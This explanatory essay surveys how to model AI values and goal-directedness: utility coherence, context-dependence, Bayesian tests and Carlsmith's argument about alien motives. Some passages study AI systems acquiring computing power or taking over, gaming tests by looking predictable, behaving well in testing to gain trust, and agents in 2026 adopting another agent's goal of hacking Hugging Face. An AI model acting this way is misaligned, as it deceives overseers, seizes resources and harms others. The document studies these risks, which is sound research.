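People's estimates also move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) tests language models for this effect with multiple-choice questions. With nine possible answers, a low number lowered the answer and a high number raised it on 85 per cent of questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93 per cent for a Qwen model. For versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 58 and 66 per cent. If the numbers had no effect and answers moved at random, the figure would be about 25 per cent. The effect also depended on how many answers were available. With only two, the instruction-trained Qwen model showed it on 2 per cent of questions.

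Anchoring distorts answers in general, so it is weak evidence about values. But it could make the monetary value a model assigns to a life depend on a number mentioned earlier in the prompt.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that utilities are robust to "framing", by which they mean different ways of asking the question, such as "Which option do you prefer?" Tversky and Kahneman instead changed how they described the outcomes, from lives saved to lives lost. A model could be unaffected by the first kind of change and still reverse its choice in the disease problem.

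### Voicing a view or holding it

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks its own modification differently in a school essay, it may be writing what it expects such an essay to contain, just as a speechwriter may draft speeches for and against a tax cut without changing her mind about taxes. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. They argue that, either way, a ranking measured in one context is unreliable in another.

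That is right about measurement, but the distinction matters for predicting what a model will do next. A model that only voices views might have one fixed aim, such as giving users the text they want. Its choices about lives and money would then change with the task because users want different text in different tasks, even though its aim stayed the same.

Coherent utilities don't prove that a model holds the values it expresses. Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of question to fit utilities to a model playing various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump only 0.13. These results don't show that the model holds both Sanders's values and Trump's. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests whether models that imitate particular people can predict how decoys and middle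 options affect those people. If a decoy changed such a model's choice, the model might only be imitating someone whose choice would change.

A neutral prompt may also elicit a role. Some researchers think that a language model has no single character of its own and can play many, including the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. If so, the utilities from a neutral prompt would belong to the assistant, much as the others belong to Sanders.

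Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical tools to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity when it reads about an outcome. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that the network computes something like a ranking of outcomes, but it would also have to compute Sanders's ranking to answer as Sanders, so the result doesn't show that the ranking is independent of context.

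Behaviour outside the task would be better evidence of a model's values. If its ranking stayed altered after it had finished the school essay and moved on to another task, we would have more reason to think that its values had changed. We could also test whether the model gives anything up for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment comes close to this test, and the rankings from bare questions failed it.

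A view that a model merely voices can still have consequences. Suppose a charity uses a model to write its newsletter and to decide which projects to mention and fund. If the model picks the projects that suit a newsletter, those projects get the money, even if the model would have chosen others when asked in private.

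## How should an agent with alien values be modelled?

Bales concludes that knowing only that an unfamiliar agent maximises expected utility wouldn't help us predict what it will do, because any behaviour, even a robot's twitching, fits some utility function.

We therefore need a fixed list of outcomes and some idea of how the agent values them. Even that isn't enough if the agent could believe anything. An agent that wants only money might take $1 instead of $100 because it thinks the $100 is counterfeit. Bales suggests also assuming that an AI system's beliefs will be fairly accurate, so that things it considers 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.

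We might learn about a system's goals from how developers train it, or assume that it has simple goals because those take less computation. But expected utility theory originally appealed to people because it seemed to predict behaviour from almost no assumptions. Suppose a system values every game of chess it wins equally, wherever and whenever it wins. Knowing that it wants to win as many games as possible is enough to predict that it will try to stay switched on and get more computers. Harris, who wrote a summary of Bales's paper, wonders whether expected utility contributes anything in such cases. It does help with questions of degree, such as how much risk of being switched off the system would accept for a faster computer.

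Bales recommends using several models together. If an AI system buys electricity for a factory, we might use expected utility to predict how much it will pay to avoid a power cut, and game theory to predict how it will bid against rivals. Its training might give us some idea of what it will do when prices are higher than any it has seen. Bales expects even a combination of models to provide only "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

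### Expecting it to relent

A consistent agent may not respond to context as people do. Suppose an AI system that manages a shipping company decides to close a small office, which will save $2 million and eliminate 40 jobs. An employee might try to change its mind by describing the closure as a betrayal of 40 families. If the system has already counted the effects on those families, the new description gives it no reason to reconsider.

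She may also assume that some trades are off limits. Most managers wouldn't consider selling the staff's medical records, but the system will sell them if it values the staff's privacy at $1 million and a buyer offers $1.1 million. Or she may expect the system to be kinder outside its usual work, such as when the company lets it choose a charity to support. But it uses the same exchange rates there, so if it gives no weight to animals when planning shipping routes, it won't donate to an animal shelter for the animals' sake.

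A $3 million fine for closing the office would make the system keep it open, and evidence that the closure would drive away the company's best customers might do the same.

### Reading a plan into a few choices

A few choices don't show that an agent has a single utility function, so they are a poor basis for predicting what it will do for years. Suppose a system chooses extra computing power over money three times in a row. It may have needed the computing power only for its current task, and an agent that chose by tossing a coin would make the same three choices one time in eight. We therefore shouldn't conclude from these choices alone that the system wants as much computing power as possible and will eventually try to take over data centres.

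Small doubts about an agent's goal add up over a long plan. If a plan has 20 steps, and at each step the agent has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the goal we attributed to it, the chance that it keeps the goal throughout is only 36 per cent.

Assuming that an agent has a particular goal may predict its behaviour for a long time but fail in new circumstances. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat. For years, we can predict everything it does by assuming that it wants the room to be at 20°C. But if we connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will turn on the air conditioner when the temperature drops, making the room even colder. An agent that wanted a warm room and understood the wiring would turn the air conditioner off.

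AI systems could have a similar limitation if, as Bales suggests, they become consistent mainly in the situations they meet most often. A utility function that fits a system's behaviour in those situations could then fail to predict its behaviour in others.

### Predicting choices in another context

To guard against both errors, we can test whether the utilities that explain an agent's choices in one context also predict its choices in another:

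1. Decide what the outcomes are before looking at any choices.
2. Observe the agent's choices in one context and fit utilities to them.
3. Use these utilities to predict its choices in a second context.
4. Compare the predictions with those of a model that has separate utilities for each context.

The first step prevents us from rescuing a failed prediction by splitting an outcome in two afterwards.

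For example, suppose an AI system runs a delivery fleet, and the outcomes are amounts of money, staff time and carbon emissions. We find that it will pay up to $50 to save an hour of staff time and up to $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions. We then put it in charge of a laboratory and offer it a free machine that would save 30 hours but emit 10 tonnes. If its utilities carry over, it should accept, because the time is worth $1,500 to it and the emissions are as bad as losing $1,000. It should refuse a machine that saves the same time but emits 20 tonnes. If it has separate utilities for the laboratory, it might refuse the first machine or accept the second.

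Now suppose we make ten such predictions. A context-independent agent's choices might still be slightly noisy, so assume it matches each prediction 95 per cent of the time. Assume a context-dependent agent matches 50 per cent of the time, because its utilities in the laboratory have nothing to do with its utilities in the fleet. The evidence then favours context-independence by a ratio of:

(0.95 / 0.5)^matches × (0.05 / 0.5)^mismatches

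Each match multiplies the ratio by 1.9, and each mismatch divides it by 10. The last column of the table replaces the 50 per cent agent with one whose utilities in the two contexts are similar but not identical, so it matches 80 per cent of the time.

| Matches out of ten | Against an agent that matches 50% | Against an agent that matches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 613 to 1 in favour of context-independence | 5.6 to 1 in favour |
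| 9 | 32 to 1 in favour | 1.2 to 1 in favour |
| 8 | 1.7 to 1 in favour | 4 to 1 against |
| 7 | 11 to 1 against | 19 to 1 against |

Eight matches out of ten is hardly evidence of context-independence, because a context-independent agent would rarely miss twice. The 80 per cent agent is also a more realistic alternative for language models, because they mostly kept the same broad ranking when Trhlik and colleagues changed the task. Ten choices aren't enough to tell the 80 per cent agent from a context-independent one, but 48 matches out of 50 would favour the context-independent agent by about 240 to 1.

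### What the sums assume

The ratios measure how much we should change our minds, so our conclusion also depends on what we believed before the test. If we had thought context-dependence 100 times as likely as context-independence, ten matches would leave us thinking context-independence about 6 times as likely as context-dependence.

The percentages also have to be right. We can check the 95 per cent by setting aside some of the fleet choices and seeing how well the fitted utilities predict them. If they predict only 70 per cent, ten matches in the laboratory favour context-independence by 29 to 1 instead of 613 to 1. The 50 per cent is reasonable only for choices that could easily go either way. Almost any agent would take a free machine that saved time and emitted nothing, so a match there is very weak evidence for context-independence.

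The formula treats each choice as independent evidence. If we asked about the same machine in ten different wordings, the answers would probably all match or all fail, so ten matches would be only slightly stronger evidence than a single match (1.9 to 1). The formula also assumes that the agent isn't trying to mislead us. An agent that knew about the test could choose whatever would make it look predictable.

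The agent's beliefs about what each option leads to must be the same in both contexts, or we must know how they differ. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that lets us work out some agents' beliefs from their choices if we already know their goals. Suppose an agent wants only to cure patients. Treatment A can work only on patients with a certain gene, and treatment B only on patients without it. As we raise the probability that a patient has the gene, the agent switches from B to A at 40 per cent. The agent must consider the treatments equally good at that point, so it must believe that A is 1.5 times as likely to cure a patient with the gene as B is to cure a patient without it, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1.

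But the agent may also care about money and believe that the treatments are equally effective and that B costs more. Levine notes that we can't infer both an agent's goals and its beliefs from its behaviour without further assumptions. So if the laboratory predictions fail, we should check whether the system thinks someone is offsetting the laboratory's emissions before concluding that it has different values there.

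With an alien agent, our list of outcomes may also be wrong. We may describe two machines as equivalent when the agent sees an important difference between them, and then even a perfectly consistent agent would fail the test. Levine asks whether an alien mind could use concepts that ours can't express. John Wentworth and David Lorell have found conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. If an agent meets those conditions, we can hope to describe its outcomes in our terms.

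### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model pursues the same goal when its surroundings change. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. The model chose the best move less often when the grids were larger or had more walls. Someone comparing its behaviour in an easy grid and a hard one could therefore mistake a lack of ability for a lack of interest in the goal.

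To avoid this problem, the researchers changed the grids in ways that kept them equally difficult. They mirrored and rotated the grids, swapped rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did.

In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up on 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The key's effect was small overall, since 97 per cent of the model's moves were still the best available.

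In another set of grids, one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. A consistent agent could do the same, because it can break a tie either way. The wasted moves are harder to explain if the model's only aim was to reach the goal, though it may have predicted that the key would be useful, as keys in games usually are. In that case the key led to a wrong prediction without changing the model's aim.

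### Agents and devices

We can also ask whether to describe something as pursuing a goal at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical workings and predicting it from its supposed beliefs and desires. For a falling stone, Newton's laws are more useful, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve. But a network that plays Go is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and it is much simpler to describe it as wanting to win.

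They define a device as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent as something that acts more or less optimally for some goal. They start with equal odds on the two and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. Both sometimes make mistakes.

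| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon it could reach in 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow route to a balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route, because a simple device would be unlikely to reach a balloon that was so hard to get to. The random path shows why such comparisons need caution, since the device description is better than the goal description but both are poor.

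One of the paths heads for one balloon, then turns back and goes to another. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents only one goal, the device description was about a trillion times better than the agent description. But when they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description became about 700 trillion times better. A context-dependent agent could therefore look mindless to someone who considered only fixed goals.

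Their model allows a change of goal at any step, with a probability that falls over time, so it can't predict what will cause a change. If an agent changes goals whenever it moves from the fleet to the laboratory, a model with separate utilities for the two jobs will do better because it can predict that change.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system pursues a particular goal. A system is directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising that function. The method takes the most random policy that achieves each level of success, then finds which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour. In practice, this means fitting β in a model much like Boltzmann rationality.

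Suppose a mouse can turn left or right at each junction of a maze, and one of the turns leads towards some cheese. If the mouse takes that turn 90 per cent of the time, the best-fitting policy does too. The average log probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual turns is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33. Guessing at random would give ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37. A mouse that wanders at random would score 0, and one that always turns towards the cheese would score 0.69.

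*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises several problems with such measures. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so the mouse scores 0 however much it wants some. If there is one piece, we can't tell whether the mouse wants that piece, any cheese, or just food. And if there are two mice, one that walks away from the cheese may have lost the scent or be trying to fool its rival.

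On one account, goal-directedness is only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. A model that fits well may be all we need to predict what a mouse does in one maze, but not in the next. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese specifically or food in general, we could put it in a maze that contains only nuts.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that separates willingness from ability. It first measures what a system can do in controlled tasks, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. A robot that can lift only six of ten boxes, and lifts all six, is fully directed towards lifting boxes.

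An observer can sometimes measure goal-directedness without proposing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* includes a way to calculate the score when the utility function is unknown. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also avoid assuming a particular goal by comparing two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy counts as more goal-directed if the second process is more likely than the first to produce it.

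They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart in 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue was whether a policy ever chose to stay in the same state, since the more goal-directed policies did this less often. They also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 with feedback on either a single token (a word or part of a word) or every token, and a classifier could distinguish these versions by their internal activity. But a system trained with sparse feedback need not have goals of its own, so the Llama 2 result is weak evidence that the method detects goals.

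### Agents as predictors

In another model of agency, from theoretical neuroscience, an agent predicts what it will observe and acts to make some of its predictions come true. Bales includes a version of this among the models that might help us understand advanced AI. Levine sets out the mathematics beside that of expected utility. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a "goal distribution" g, which gives high probabilities to the observations it wants. Its surprise at an observation x is −ln g(x), and it chooses the plan with the lowest value of:

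expected surprise − expected information

A creature whose goal distribution g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Suppose g gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. The surprise is then about 0.11 for feeling warm and 2.30 for feeling cold. With a coat, the creature has an 80 per cent chance of feeling warm, so its expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 ≈ 0.55. Without one, the chance is 30 per cent and the expected surprise is about 1.64.

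If we define u(x) as ln g(x), minimising expected surprise in this part of the formula is the same as maximising expected utility. The other part makes the predictor value information for its own sake, whereas a utility maximiser that cares only about warmth would seek information only if it might change what it does. Given two equally warm rooms, the predictor would choose the one with a window, even if nothing outside could affect its plans.

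Once the agent had learned all it could from the view, it might prefer the other room. An observer who had listed only the two rooms as outcomes would think the agent's preferences had changed, although it was following the same rule throughout. So an agent that fails a test of context-independence might be curious, and we could test for this by checking whether its choices depend on what it has already learned.

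Levine presents this view partly as a response to the amount of computation that exact calculation requires. A utility maximiser needs perfectly updated beliefs and has to compare an enormous number of possible futures. The predictor chooses from a limited set of beliefs and gets some of the benefits of planning by seeking information directly. It may therefore be a better model of an agent with limited computing power, even one whose goals we don't understand.

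### How human-like must an AI's motives be?

We might use these methods to discover that an AI system has strange values and still not know whether it is dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that a much more capable system with such drives would destroy what we value. Carlsmith disputes the second claim in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote shortly before he joined Anthropic.

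He calls a system's motives "human-like" if they use human concepts, even if no human shares those motives. A system that maximised the number of paperclips, in our ordinary sense of the word, would have human-like motives, while one that pursued something that only resembled paperclips during training would have alien ones.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI system with long-term goals would need almost exactly the right goals if it pursued them as far as possible. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and refuse to take actions like resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such a system applies its concepts to the actions it is considering, which he argues requires less precision than using them to design the whole future.

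He imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second system may still reject every dangerous lie it has a chance to tell. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise most new photographs of cats, even though people can design images that fool it but not a human. Producing the most cat-like image possible requires a better concept of a cat than sorting ordinary photographs does.

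The comparison is weaker if the system searches hard for ways to succeed. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans for winning a contract, 100 of which involve lying, and schmonesty rules out 99 of those 100. If the system picks at random from the 901 plans that remain, it will lie about once in 900 contracts. If it picks the most profitable plan, and that plan is the one that still involves lying, it will lie every time.

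Carlsmith sees this as one of the main difficulties with his approach. It would arise even for a system with our exact concept of honesty, since there may be ways to seize power without lying. His argument is therefore more convincing for systems that have few opportunities to seize power, and he wants developers to limit those opportunities as well as shape the systems' motives.

He also thinks a single ambitious drive needn't decide what a system does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of a system's many drives to be impossible to satisfy, so the system will always want more resources. But its other motives, or its fear of failing, could outweigh that drive unless it could take over with almost no risk or sacrifice.

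We can easily mispredict a system with motives like these if we treat it as maximising one utility function over outcomes. Suppose it refuses to lie, and we model it as wanting to minimise the number of lies it tells. We would then expect it to lie now if that would prevent it from telling five lies later, but it would refuse. We could say that its utility function today depends only on whether it lies now, and that tomorrow it will have another that depends only on whether it lies then. That fits its behaviour, but it is simpler to say that it follows a rule against lying.

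Carlsmith argues that strange motives can produce safe behaviour. His evidence is that language models already follow instructions fairly reliably in situations unlike their training. He adds that when they have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued goals people can understand, such as completing a task. Levine describes a more recent case from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. It was understandable, which fits Carlsmith's observation, but the agents still failed to reject a harmful plan.

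Carlsmith doesn't think developers should be comfortable relying on alien motives. Strange concepts make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation, and the system, unlike an image classifier, might behave well during testing only so that people will trust it with more power. He hopes less capable systems will be safe enough to help researchers find a more dependable way to build the most powerful ones.
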